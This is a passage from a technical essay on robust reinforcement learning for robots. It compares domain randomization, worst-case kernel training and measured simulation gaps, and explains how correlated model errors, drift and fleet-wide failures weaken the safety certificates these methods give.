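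Wang and Si therefore also measure a policy's *transient value*, its cumulative reward relative to the robust average. Suppose the true kernel allows 0.1 more reward per step than the worst kernel does. After T steps, a learner with regret 3√T is then ahead of the robust average by 0.1T − 3√T. It is 22.5 behind after 225 steps, draws level after 900 and stays ahead from then on. If the true kernel is the worst one, nothing offsets the reward lost to exploration, and the deficit keeps growing.

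To limit this deficit, Wang and Si construct a policy that starts by following the best stationary policy for a candidate worst kernel. After each step, a sequential test checks whether the observed transitions still fit that kernel. If the test rejects the kernel, the robot switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. Later stages are longer and use a stricter test to make false alarms rarer. When the candidate is wrong, the expected time to detect this grows only logarithmically as the test gets stricter.

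This policy is still robust-optimal, and its cumulative deficit stays below a constant however long the robot runs. The constant is of the same order as the largest difference in long-run advantage between starting states under the worst kernel. However, constructing the policy requires a candidate worst kernel, so the engineer again has to search the coupled set.

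## Does training across many simulators protect against a shared shift?

Robotics engineers usually don't search for a worst-case kernel. They train one policy on many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, a method called *domain randomization*. This keeps errors correlated across states, and the resulting policies often work on real robots when the shift lies within the sampled range. But training maximizes the average return over the draws, so it gives no lower bound on the return in any one environment.

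### One draw per episode

At the start of each training episode, the computer draws a vector ξ of parameters, such as friction, mass and motor delay, from a distribution ν. It keeps ξ fixed until the episode ends. Training looks for the policy that solves

max over π of E[ R(π, P_ξ) ], with ξ drawn from ν.

A single ξ determines every row of the kernel, so the simulator never produces a floor that is grippy at the start and slick at the dock. If the crate robot trains on floors drawn evenly between the two extremes, pushing returns about 0.50 on average and the trolley returns 0.43. The robot therefore learns to push, which is also the better option in the worst-case calculation over the friction line.

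The timing of the draw matters because, if the computer drew a new floor at every step, each outcome would have the same probability as under the average kernel. The robot would then in effect train on a single ordinary MDP.

If a slick floor makes both pushing and braking worse, pushing returns 0.51 on average but only 0.32 on the slickest floor. Domain randomization still leads to pushing because pushing has the higher average return, although the trolley is better on the slickest 31 percent of floors. A robust policy, which is optimized for the worst case, uses the trolley.

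One parameter can also represent several causes that have the same effect. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) varies gravity from run to run, because wrong values for a drone's mass, thrust coefficients and battery voltage all produce a steady error in thrust.

The draw links the states, but it links the parameters only if the designer arranges this. If a designer draws the strength of each of four motors independently and uniformly between 70 and 130 percent of nominal, all four will be below 80 percent in only about one episode in 1,300. But a low battery weakens all the motors together, so the real robot may spend much of its time in a condition that almost never occurred in training.

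### A hidden environment

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) model domain randomization as a *latent MDP*, also called a hidden-model or multi-model MDP. At the start of each episode, one MDP is drawn at random from a set and stays the same for all H steps. The robot isn't told which MDP it is in, but earlier transitions are evidence about it, so the best policy generally depends on history.

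Chen and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as the best possible return in the real environment minus the policy's return there. Their three main assumptions are that the real environment is one of the simulators, that training finds the best history-dependent policy for the latent MDP, and that in every simulator the robot can get from any state to any other in an expected D steps or fewer. As in the average-reward problem, the last assumption rules out irreversible mistakes.

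Their proof starts with a simple observation about averages. Suppose there are M equally likely simulators and some policy has a gap of at most C in each. The randomized policy has the best average return, so its average gap is also at most C. No gap can be negative, so its gap in any single simulator is at most MC. Chen and colleagues then construct a policy that learns as it acts and has a small C. The resulting bound on the gap is of the order

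D √(M³ H log(MH)).

The loss per step therefore goes to zero as runs get longer. Every policy loses at least on the order of √(DMH) on some such problem. If every two simulators differ clearly in at least one state and action, the gap grows only with a power of log H, because the robot can try that action in that state, identify its environment and act optimally from then on.

These results explain why randomization combined with memory can work, but they are too loose to certify a robot. With ten simulators, D = 10, rewards between 0 and 1, and constants ignored, the general bound is larger than the highest possible return until H reaches about 1.7 million steps, which is more than nine hours at 50 decisions per second.

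For infinitely many simulators, Chen and colleagues divide C by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one, and add a small term for the remaining difference. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that this probability is rarely large when the parameters are continuous. If a robot has 13 unknown parameters, and a simulator counts as close when each parameter falls within a particular fifth of its range, only one draw in 1.2 billion is close and the bound grows by that factor.

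Hu and colleagues instead study a policy that minimizes the largest gap over the family. For linear systems with quadratic costs and noisy observations, they prove a bound that grows with √H and a measure of the family's complexity, and that does not divide by a small probability. The family is coupled because each member is a complete system. But training now requires solving a worst-case problem over a coupled set, and Hu and colleagues assume that this succeeds. They also still assume that the real system belongs to the family.

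Finding the policy that does best on average across simulators can be hard, as can finding the one that does best in the worst case over a finite list of kernels. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) prove in *RL for Latent MDPs* that learning even a roughly optimal policy takes at least on the order of (SA)^M episodes for some latent MDPs with M simulators, S states and A actions. With ten states and two actions, that is about 3 million episodes for five simulators and 10 trillion for ten. The paper also gives faster algorithms for simulators that are sufficiently different from each other, under further assumptions.

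### Weighting the bad draws

An engineer who wants more caution can train on the worst part of the family. The *conditional value at risk* at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of the draws. It equals the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst case over the sampled family as α approaches 0. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) develops a similar theory for an unknown parameter, with the Bayesian average and the robust worst case as its two limits.

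Each draw is a complete parameter vector, so the bad draws are floors that could exist. When slickness harms both pushing and braking, pushing returns an average of 0.34 on the worst tenth of floors. Training with α = 0.1 therefore results in using the trolley, while training with α above about 0.6 results in pushing. A small α makes training less efficient, because most simulated runs contribute nothing to the estimate of the tail.

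*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes EPOpt, a 2017 method that trains on this objective and updates its set of simulators as data arrive from the real robot. He and Xu group it with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to apply destabilizing forces to the robot. But if the second network can choose a new force in every state, no shared cause links the errors across states, and the method is closer to training on a rectangular set. He and Xu think the caution of both methods is worthwhile when the real environment is unknown and failure is expensive, but needlessly reduces performance otherwise.

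### Working out which floor it is

A robot that can identify its environment doesn't need one compromise policy for the whole family of environments. In *rapid motor adaptation*, a 2021 method, the policy receives a compressed description of the environment, which the simulator can supply during training. A second network learns to estimate this description from the robot's recent history, and its estimate replaces the simulator's description on the real robot. He and Xu report that a four-legged Unitree A1 adapted in this way within a fraction of a second. In a related experiment, a network trained on histories from randomized simulators controlled the two-legged robot Digit as it walked outdoors, without further training.

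As with the test push and the two brakes, early results are evidence about later states. But the robot has to move before it has any evidence, so adaptation can't prevent a failure on the first push. The second network was also trained only on the sampled family, so its estimates may be poor outside that family. He and Xu add that robots often combine adaptation with randomization and a better simulator, and that separating their contributions would take experiments that change one at a time.

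### Fitting the ranges to real data

Engineers can also narrow the sampling distribution with recordings from the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze a method that does this before training. It chooses the mean and covariance of a normal distribution over ξ to maximize

Σ log E[ P_ξ(s, a, s′) ],

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions and the expectation over ξ.

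Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, the fitted distribution shrinks to a point at the true parameters. The proof assumes that the real system belongs to the family, that the data distinguish the true parameters from every other distribution the method could choose, and that some regularity conditions hold. Under slightly stronger conditions, more than half of the draws eventually fall within any chosen distance of the truth. This would remove the tiny probability from the bound for infinitely many simulators, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

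The expectation is inside the sum, so the fit treats every transition as though it had its own draw of ξ. The fit therefore omits the link between states, although that link returns when the policy trains. On the warehouse floor, both success probabilities are linear in the floor parameter θ, so the expected probabilities depend only on the mean of θ. A distribution concentrated on the medium floor fits the data exactly as well as one spread over slick and grippy floors with the same mean, so no amount of data will lead the method to narrow the range.

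The proof's second requirement excludes this case. Without that requirement, Fickinger and colleagues show only that the fit approaches the set of distributions that can't be told apart using the data. A likelihood that used one ξ for the entire dataset could distinguish them, because a medium floor and a mixture of extreme floors predict different combinations of results.

Once a successful fit has shrunk the distribution to a point, the robot is again training on a single simulator and has no protection against anything that simulator omits.

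### Thirty flights

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the effect of the sampling range on two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. They estimated each drone's parameters from manual flights, then trained four policies for each drone, one with no randomization and three with every parameter varying by up to 10, 20 or 30 percent. They trained a ninth policy on ranges wide enough to cover drones of both sizes. Each policy made three 12-second flights around a figure-eight track with seven gates. The table gives the number of gates passed in each flight and in simulated flights from the same starting conditions.

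| Randomization | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| ±10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| ±20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| ±30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |
| Wide ranges for both | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

The policies without randomization were among the best in simulation and by far the worst in reality. A randomization range of 10 percent fixed most of this. Wider ranges made the drones slower. The 5-inch drone averaged 8.7 meters per second with a 10 percent range and 7.0 with 30 percent. Each result comes from one trained network and three flights, so small differences between the randomized policies may be due to chance.

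The flights included a shared shift, because the battery was full for the first flight and nearly empty by the third, which can weaken all four motors together. The randomized policies' gate counts varied by at most one over the three flights. The simulator has a single maximum propeller speed for all the motors, so training probably included similar conditions.

The policies did much worse outside the sampled ranges. Ferede and colleagues ran each drone's policies 1,000 times in the other drone's simulator, and they crashed in at least 99.8 percent of the runs, even with 30 percent randomization. But a policy can still work on a drone outside the family it trained on. The ninth policy trained on drones whose four motors had turning effects around one axis that were each within 50 units of a common value. The measured values for the 3-inch drone ranged from 479 to 650, too wide a spread for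 any drone in that family, yet the policy passed 31 gates in every flight.

None of these policies had memory. Ferede and colleagues tried adding recent states or actions to the inputs but saw no clear improvement in simulation. Giving the network the true parameters didn't clearly help either. Either one fixed way of flying suits most of the sampled drones, or the network didn't learn to use the extra information. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training or different settings might change the result.

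Another 2025 experiment varied the robot's body. According to He and Xu, policies trained on about a thousand simulated bodies walked on a real Unitree Go2 and on the humanoid H1, neither of which was in the training set. He and Xu also graded 185 claims about transfer in robot learning, including many that don't involve randomization. Only 15 had both a comparison that isolated the cause of the improvement and a measure of variation between runs. They found no independent replication that met their definition.

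### Average against worst case

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare randomization with worst-case training on the same uncertainty set. They estimate the unknown parameters of a linear system with quadratic costs from N experiments, then compare three designs. The first treats the estimate as exact. The second, worst-case training, minimizes the largest gap over an ellipsoid around the estimate, and the third, randomization, minimizes the average cost over the same ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is coupled because it is a set of complete systems, so the comparison doesn't test rectangular training.

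Trusting the estimate can fail badly when data are scarce. In one of their examples, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 at every step without control, and the objective penalizes control heavily. An engineer who estimates 1.01 will choose a controller that subtracts 0.0424 times the state. The real state then grows without limit, by a factor of about 1.008 per step. A worst-case design over a suitable interval that includes 1.05 prevents this.

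With enough data, the excess cost of all three designs falls in proportion to 1/N, but Fujinami and colleagues prove a better upper bound for randomization than for the worst-case design. The bound for randomization adds up the harm from errors in each direction of parameter space, while the bound for the worst-case design treats every direction as if it were the most harmful one. For a system with 18 unknown parameters, the second bound could be about 18 times larger. Fujinami and colleagues only conjecture that the worst-case design is less efficient, since a larger upper bound doesn't prove it.

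Their simulations are consistent with the conjecture. Across 500 random seeds, randomization and the worst-case design both stabilized a system with 18 unknown parameters after fewer experiments than the design based on the estimate alone. With more data, excess cost fell faster under randomization than under the worst-case design.

This setting is unusually favorable to averaging. An unstable system has infinite loss, so a controller that fails on any part of the ellipsoid with positive probability has infinite average loss. Minimizing the average therefore rules out trading a small risk of instability for better results elsewhere. In the crate problem the loss is finite, so domain randomization can accept a small risk of failure in exchange for better results elsewhere, and it does.

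Fujinami and colleagues' algorithm uses a fixed sample of systems and, at each step, ignores those that the current controller fails to stabilize. They have no proof that it converges. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) instead uses newly sampled systems in each training episode, and shows how to compute an optimal controller efficiently this way.

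### Outside the sampled family

The main practical argument for domain randomization is that it scales to many parameters. A grid of parameter values soon becomes too large to check as parameters are added, but drawing values at random is almost as easy with 13 parameters as with one. Training is also fast. He and Xu cite a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal that learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, using thousands of simulated robots in parallel.

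The lack of a certificate is a serious objection if failures are damaging, but an engineer can obtain a weaker certificate by testing. Suppose they compute the finished policy's expected return in each of 299 newly drawn simulators. With 95 percent confidence, the policy's expected return is below the lowest of those 299 values in at most 1 percent of the family. This holds for any number of parameters. But the 1 percent is measured under the distribution the engineer chose for the test, and the real robot may be in that 1 percent or outside the family altogether.

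Widening the ranges covers more environments but can make the policy too cautious, as the drones' speeds suggest. Da and colleagues add that heavy randomization can prevent training from converging, and they describe curricula that begin with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves. In *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025), a neural network learns the sampling distribution during training. These methods make wide ranges easier to train on, but a policy without memory must still use the same rule in every environment in the family.

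Effects that the simulator omits are a harder problem, because no parameter range includes them. In a 2018 experiment that He and Xu describe, randomizing the dynamics wasn't enough to transfer a walking policy to a four-legged robot. The researchers first had to improve the model of its motors, then randomized the remaining uncertainty. In another experiment from that year, a robot trained with randomized images and dynamics succeeded in about 90 percent of its attempts at the easiest cloth task, but in only 47 percent of its attempts to hang cloth and 40 percent of its attempts to fold it diagonally. He and Xu conclude that, for soft objects, transferring something other than a complete policy, such as a single flinging motion, helps more than randomizing harder.

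Randomizing a parameter can make up for a missing effect, as randomizing gravity does for a weak battery. This doesn't work if the missing effect has a different pattern, such as a motor that weakens only when hot. Fujinami and colleagues think tolerance of errors outside the model is a key reason for the method's success in robotics, but their theorems assume the real system has the same form as the simulated ones.

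## What does a rectangular guarantee certify when errors are correlated?

A rectangular guarantee certifies a lower bound on a policy's expected return if every row of the true kernel lies in its own set. The bound then holds however the errors in different rows are related, though it may be far too low. But a shared error can push every row out of its set at once. A bound on expected return also protects against accidents less than it may seem to, especially for a fleet of robots that all run the same policy.

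### Spilled oil

The real kernel may change over time as batteries run down, motors heat up, or oil spills on the dock between the push and the stop. The rectangular bound for a stationary policy still holds even if the kernel changes at every step in response to anything that has happened so far, as long as the row used at each step lies in its uncertainty set.

To see why, let v be the policy's worst-case values from robust value iteration. By the robust Bellman equation, every row in the set satisfies

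v(s) ≤ E[ r + γ v(s′) ].

Apply this at the first step with the row in force then, at the second step with the row in force then, and so on. After T steps,

v(s₀) ≤ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_{T−1} + γᵀv(s_T) ].

The last term vanishes as T grows, so the expected return is at least v(s₀). This holds even if different visits to the same state use different rows.

The engineer also doesn't have to lower the bound to allow for drift, because an adversary gains nothing against a stationary policy by changing the rows over time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves this in two forms. If the kernel can react to the current state and the action the robot has just chosen, a stationary policy's worst case is its value over the sa-rectangular extension. If it can react only to the state, the worst case is the value over the s-rectangular extension.

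The distinction matters for randomized policies. In the earlier example, where action 1 works with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees a success probability of one half. If p can change after the coin lands, the guarantee drops to zero. A person who sees which way the robot has started to move can react in this way, but a worn floor can't.

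Policies with memory have no such protection. In the repeated version of that game, with p either 0 or 1, a robot that remembers the first result guarantees 4.29 against a fixed p. If p can switch after the first try, the same robot guarantees only 0.45, while one that tosses a coin every time still guarantees 2.37.

Drift can also invalidate a coupled certificate. Pushing the crate has a worst-case return of 0.49 if the floor's friction stays the same for the whole run. If the floor is grippy during the push and oily by the time the crate reaches the dock, the return is 0.32, the same as the rectangular figure. In a more extreme example from the notes, a robot moves between two states. From either state, its next state is the first with probability λ and the second otherwise, and it earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the first state, no fixed λ brings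 the return below 4.99. But an adversary who alternates between λ = 0 and λ = 1 can make the robot change state at every step, so it earns nothing.

If friction changes over time but is the same across the whole floor at any one moment, it still links all the states the robot might be in at that moment. Drift breaks only the link between a state the robot visits now and one it visits later. For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot starts in X, where it succeeds with probability p, or in Y, where it succeeds with probability 1 − p. Its average chance of success is one half, however p changes later. To model this kind of drift, the notes let the adversary pick a kernel from the coupled set before seeing the current state. Evaluating a policy then requires dynamic programming over the adversary's beliefs about where the robot is.

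Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that such drift never lowers a stationary policy's worst case if the reward doesn't depend on the next state and the set is compact, convex and weakly compatible, as many factor models are. Under these conditions, the set has the same worst case as its rectangular extension, so drift can't lower it.

An engineer who knows that friction is shared, but not that it will stay constant during a run, therefore has a good reason to keep the lower, rectangular bound.

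### More data about the wrong system

A table estimated from a simulator can be wrong because the simulator ran only a limited number of times, which is *sampling error*, or because the simulator differs from reality, which is *bias*. More runs reduce only the sampling error.

Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that trains in a simulator. As with the mixture models, more episodes only bring the policy's worst-case value closer to the best achievable for the radius the designer chose. They don't change whether the real system lies in the uncertainty set.

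The outcome can be worse when the radius comes from a statistical formula. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.95 in the simulator but 0.93 in reality, because the simulator's motor delay is too short. The simulated and real distributions then differ by an L1 distance of 0.04 in every row. With ten states and two actions, Petrik and Russell's formula gives a radius of about 0.16 for 1,000 simulated observations of each row. The adversary can then lower each success probability to 0.87, so the certified success probability for the whole task is 0.87¹⁰, or about 0.25. The certificate is true, because the real success probability is 0.93¹⁰, or about 0.48.

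With 100,000 observations the radius is 0.016. The adversary can lower each probability only to 0.942, so the certificate rises to 0.55, but that guarantee is false. With less data, the radius was larger and happened to cover the bias. Because the bias is the same in every row, every true row on the robot's path now lies outside its set in the harmful direction.

Measurements on the real system can reveal bias, but they can themselves share a bias. If engineers collect all their data with one robot and one miscalibrated camera on one dry afternoon, the same errors affect every row of the estimate.

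### A hundred intervals at 95 percent

Suppose the engineers have real data on 100 rows, each with one unknown probability, and build an interval for each that contains the true value with probability 95 percent. The certificate's condition is met only if all 100 intervals contain their true values. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If a common cause makes the intervals either all miss or all contain their true values, the probability is 95 percent.

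The probability that all the intervals hold at once can even be zero. This can happen with as few as twenty intervals, if each one fails on a different twentieth of the possible datasets. So the 95 percent figures don't guarantee any positive probability of covering the whole kernel unless the engineers know something about the dependence between misses. The wider intervals described earlier avoid this problem. They divide a 5 percent chance of error equally among the rows, so the chances of a miss add up to at most 5 percent however the misses are related.

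However, the probability that the set contains the kernel is a poor guide to whether the bound will hold. In the earlier task, with 100 states and an estimated return of 0.8, each estimate that is one standard error too high lowers the return by 0.001. With 95 percent intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors to either side, the rectangular bound is 0.8 − 100 × 1.96 × 0.001, or about 0.60. If the errors are independent, the set contains the kernel only 0.6 percent of the time, but the total error in the return has a standard deviation of just 0.01. The bound is therefore almost 20 standard deviations below the estimate and practically never fails.

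If all 100 errors are equal, the kernel is in the set 95 percent of the time. But the bound fails whenever the common error exceeds 1.96 standard errors in the harmful direction, which has a probability of 2.5 percent. The shared error makes the set far more likely to contain the truth and the bound less reliable. With independent errors, about five rows lie outside their intervals and the slack in the other 95 more than compensates. With a shared error there is no slack to draw on when it is needed. (These figures are for a policy that the engineers chose before they saw the data.)

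### Dropped crates

Expected return and safety can rank policies very differently. If the floor has one friction value, pushing the crate has a higher guaranteed return than using the trolley, but only because pushing is faster. In its worst case, pushing loses the crate in 46 percent of runs, while the trolley never loses it.

In this problem, the robot earns a reward only for a delivery, and a successful push always delivers at the second step, so the return from pushing is 0.9 times the probability of success. The rectangular bound of 0.32 therefore certifies a success probability of at least 0.36.

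In general, the conversion needs limits on what a run can earn. Suppose no run returns more than M, and no run with an accident returns more than m, which is less than M. If accidents have probability q, the expected return is at most (1 − q)M + qm. A certified return of b then implies

q ≤ (M − b) / (M − m).

With M = 10, m = 0 and b = 9.5, the accident probability is at most 5 percent. But a robot may have an accident late in a run, after collecting most of the reward. If such a run can still return 9, the same certificate allows accidents in up to half of all runs. If it can return 9.5, the certificate doesn't limit accidents.

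Discounting weakens the conversion further. Suppose the only reward is a penalty of 1 for an accident, and a robust evaluation shows that the expected discounted penalty is at most 0.01. An accident within the first T steps incurs a discounted penalty of at least γᵀ, so its probability is at most 0.01/γᵀ. With γ = 0.9, this bound is about 8 percent for the first 20 steps. From 44 steps on, it exceeds 100 percent and is uninformative.

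Bounding the accident probability directly is better. The engineer fixes the number of steps, drops the discount, assigns a value of 1 to the first accident and computes the highest expected total the adversary can achieve. Dynamic programming still works with rectangular sets if the state includes the time step, and the bound also holds if the model drifts within the set. For a fixed policy, this is about as easy as any other robust evaluation, but finding a policy that keeps several such quantities within limits can be NP-hard.

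### A thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 robots run the same policy and each fails with probability 10 percent. If the failures are independent, the number of robots that fail is almost always between 70 and 130. If a single cause decides the outcome for every robot, all 1,000 fail one time in ten and none fail otherwise. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them using a bound on one robot's expected return.

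Which case applies depends on the source of the 10 percent. If it comes from chance events within each run, such as a crate jamming, and these are independent across robots, the certificate still holds under a shared model error as long as the kernel stays in the set. All the robots face the same unexpected floor, but the policy fails at most 10 percent of the time on any floor in the set, so about 100 robots or fewer fail.

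This is an advantage over training for the average case. A policy that averages 90 percent success across randomized simulators might always fail on a tenth of the floors. If the whole fleet works in one warehouse, every robot may be on such a floor.

The certificate doesn't protect the fleet from an event that affects every robot in the same run, such as a network outage or a cold night. Each robot's kernel can correctly include a 10 percent chance of the event and lie inside the set. But an MDP for one robot doesn't model whether the others fail at the same time, so the engineer needs a model of the whole fleet.

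The robots also share one confidence level. If the set contains the true kernel with 95 percent confidence, the remaining 5 percent is the chance that all 1,000 robots lose their certificate together, not the fraction of robots that lose it.

Tests can mislead in the same way. Suppose 30 robots all succeed in one building. If each robot failed independently with probability 10 percent, this would happen only 4 percent of the time, so it is good evidence that the failure rate is lower. But if a property of the building decides the outcome for all of them, a 10 percent failure rate would still produce this result 90 percent of the time, so it is hardly evidence at all. Running one robot in each of 30 buildings would be a better test.

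### Approximate worst cases

For a small table of states, robust value iteration can compute the worst-case value to any accuracy. But many learned policies are neural networks that act on camera images or joint angles, and a second network estimates their values, so their worst-case values are usually only approximate.

The argument about drift shows what an approximation costs. Suppose the estimate v̂ satisfies the Bellman inequality in every state except for an error of at most ε:

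v̂(s) ≤ E[ r + γ v̂(s′) ] + ε, for every row in the set.

The errors along a run then add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). The policy's return is therefore at least v̂(s₀) − ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, the engineer must subtract 0.1 from the estimate if γ is 0.9, and 1 if γ is 0.99.

This correction is valid only if ε bounds the error in every state the robot could reach under any kernel in the set. Training typically measures average error over the states in its data, but an adversary could steer the robot to states where the estimate is much worse. If engineers instead train a second network to find damaging disturbances, the result can overstate the guarantee because the search may miss the worst ones.

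Liu and Xu consider approximating values with weighted sums of known features. For sets based on the Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared divergence, the worst-case values need not have this form even if the nominal model is linear in the features, and the resulting errors can grow from step to step. For total variation, they find a d-rectangular setting where the values do have this form, and their learning guarantee applies to that setting.

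### Measuring the gap

Instead of guessing a radius, an engineer can try to measure how wrong the model is. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compute a bound g(x, u) that can vary with the state x and the action u. For each coordinate of the state it satisfies

| E[ f̂(x, u, w) ] − f(x, u) | ≤ g(x, u),

where f is a simple mathematical model's prediction of the next state, f̂ is the next state in a more detailed reference system, and w is random noise.

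They run the reference system 1,000 times for each action from each of many sampled states and average the results. They then fit the smallest g of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that covers all the observed differences. Finally, they add one margin for the error in the averages and another for states between the sampled ones. For the second margin, they assume that the next state changes at a limited rate as the current state changes, and estimate this rate from data. This assumption is less plausible when a robot touches something, since tiny changes in its position can then greatly alter the forces on it.

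The controller must handle any next state within a measured distance g of the model's prediction, which amounts to a rectangular set.

Sangeerth and colleagues used simulators as their reference systems, Gazebo for a small wheeled robot and PyBullet for a pendulum. They leave measurements of real systems to future work, so their guarantee covers only the step from a simple model to a better simulator. In Gazebo, a controller based on an earlier gap function, which ignored noise, collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. With 95 percent confidence, its collision probability from that position in that simulator is below 0.3 percent.

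The theorem guarantees less than this because it bounds only the expected next state. Sangeerth and colleagues conclude that the expected trajectory avoids the obstacles, but some individual runs can collide even when the average path is clear.

The proof also doesn't establish that the stated probability of 95.95 percent holds jointly across states and actions. It adds up the chances of error for the robot's three coordinates, which is valid under any dependence between them. But it bounds the error in the averages for one state and action at a time, while a trajectory passes through many states. The reported chance of error for the first coordinate's average is 0.0028, and adding this up over the 441 actions available in a single state gives more than 1. The inequality behind the 0.0028 is crude, so the true joint coverage may be much better than this sum suggests.

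The bounds are also wide. For each position coordinate, g is about 0.112, although the mathematical model moves the robot by at most 0.01 per time step. Unsampled states can add a lot to such a bound. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) fits g with a neural network, again using simulators as the reference. For one coordinate of a wheeled robot, the fitted gap was at most 0.11, but the paper's formula adds about 0.2 for points between the samples.

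Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap between model and hardware on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a robot testbed at Georgia Tech. They gave the real system and a simple model the same command from randomly sampled states and recorded how far apart the two ended up after one model step. Their estimate of the gap, Λ, is the largest difference in N samples. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new sample from the same distribution exceeds Λ with probability at most ε. For 100 samples and 95 percent confidence, ε is about 3 percent.

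That applies to a single step. In a run of 100 steps, with a 3 percent chance per step, three steps exceed Λ on average. To keep the chance that any of the 100 steps exceeds Λ to at most 5 percent, however the errors depend on one another, ε would have to be 0.0005, which takes about 6,000 samples. The states in the run would also have to follow the sampling distribution, but a new controller may visit different states.

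Akella and colleagues then tested controllers in simulation by adding a random disturbance of size at most Λ, drawn anew at every step, which treats the model error as independent noise. Suppose the disturbances add up along one dimension, with no feedback to correct them. After 100 steps, independent draws typically shift the robot by about 6Λ, because they mostly cancel. A constant bias of size Λ, such as one caused by a slightly oversized wheel, shifts it by 100Λ. Both patterns of error satisfy the measured bound. A worst-case calculation over the rectangular set would include the constant bias, but random draws will almost never produce it. The controllers did work on both hardware platforms without further tuning, so the bias there was probably small or the controllers corrected it.

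A guarantee doesn't depend on how errors at different steps are related if it treats the whole run as a single measurement. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) draw a set of planning problems at random, execute plans for them on the true system, and record the largest distance between the planned and actual positions in each run. With 99 problems, the fifth-largest of these distances is a 95 percent bound for the next problem. The robot then plans with all obstacles enlarged and the goal region shrunk by that distance. The recorded distances already include the effect of a constant bias that builds up over the run.

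Whole-run calibration needs much less theory than an uncertainty set, and it bounds the probability of failure rather than an expected return. Its main weakness is that the 95 percent guarantee is an average over planning problems. A robot could meet it while always failing on 5 percent of problems, which might be all the problems on oily floors. In theory, the recorded distance should also cover every plan that works in the nominal model, but Natraj and colleagues try only a finite selection.

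Future problems must also come from the same distribution as the calibration problems. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a failure detector on whole trajectories, warns that its guarantee doesn't strictly hold once the environment changes, hardware wears or sensors drift. Calibrating on whole trajectories accounts for correlation within each trajectory, but not for these later changes, which affect many trajectories at once.

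*Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026), which concerns robots that handle deformable objects, notes that the true disturbance usually can't be observed on a real robot, so its method compares the predicted next observation with the one the perception system reports. The difference combines modeling error with camera error, and a steady camera error could hide a steady modeling error of the opposite sign.

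### What a safety claim would have to state

A claim that 1,000 crate robots are safe would need statements like these, with numbers that the engineers can defend:

- In any run of up to 100 steps, a robot drops its crate with probability at most 2 percent.
- The 2 percent is a proven upper limit for every kernel in a specified set, not the highest failure rate that a search happened to find.
- The kernel may change within the set during a run, and may react to the robot's state but not to the action it has just chosen.
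- Measurements on real robots show with 95 percent confidence that the set contains all the rows together. The claim names the floors, battery levels and robots in the data, and any assumption about how errors in different rows depend on each other.
- The other 5 percent applies to the whole fleet at once, as does any outage or software fault that could stop every robot in the same run. The claim gives the largest number of robots that could fail together and the number of failures after which the operator will stop the rest.
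- The claim lapses if the tires, the floor coating or the control software changes, until new measurements show that the kernel is still in the set.
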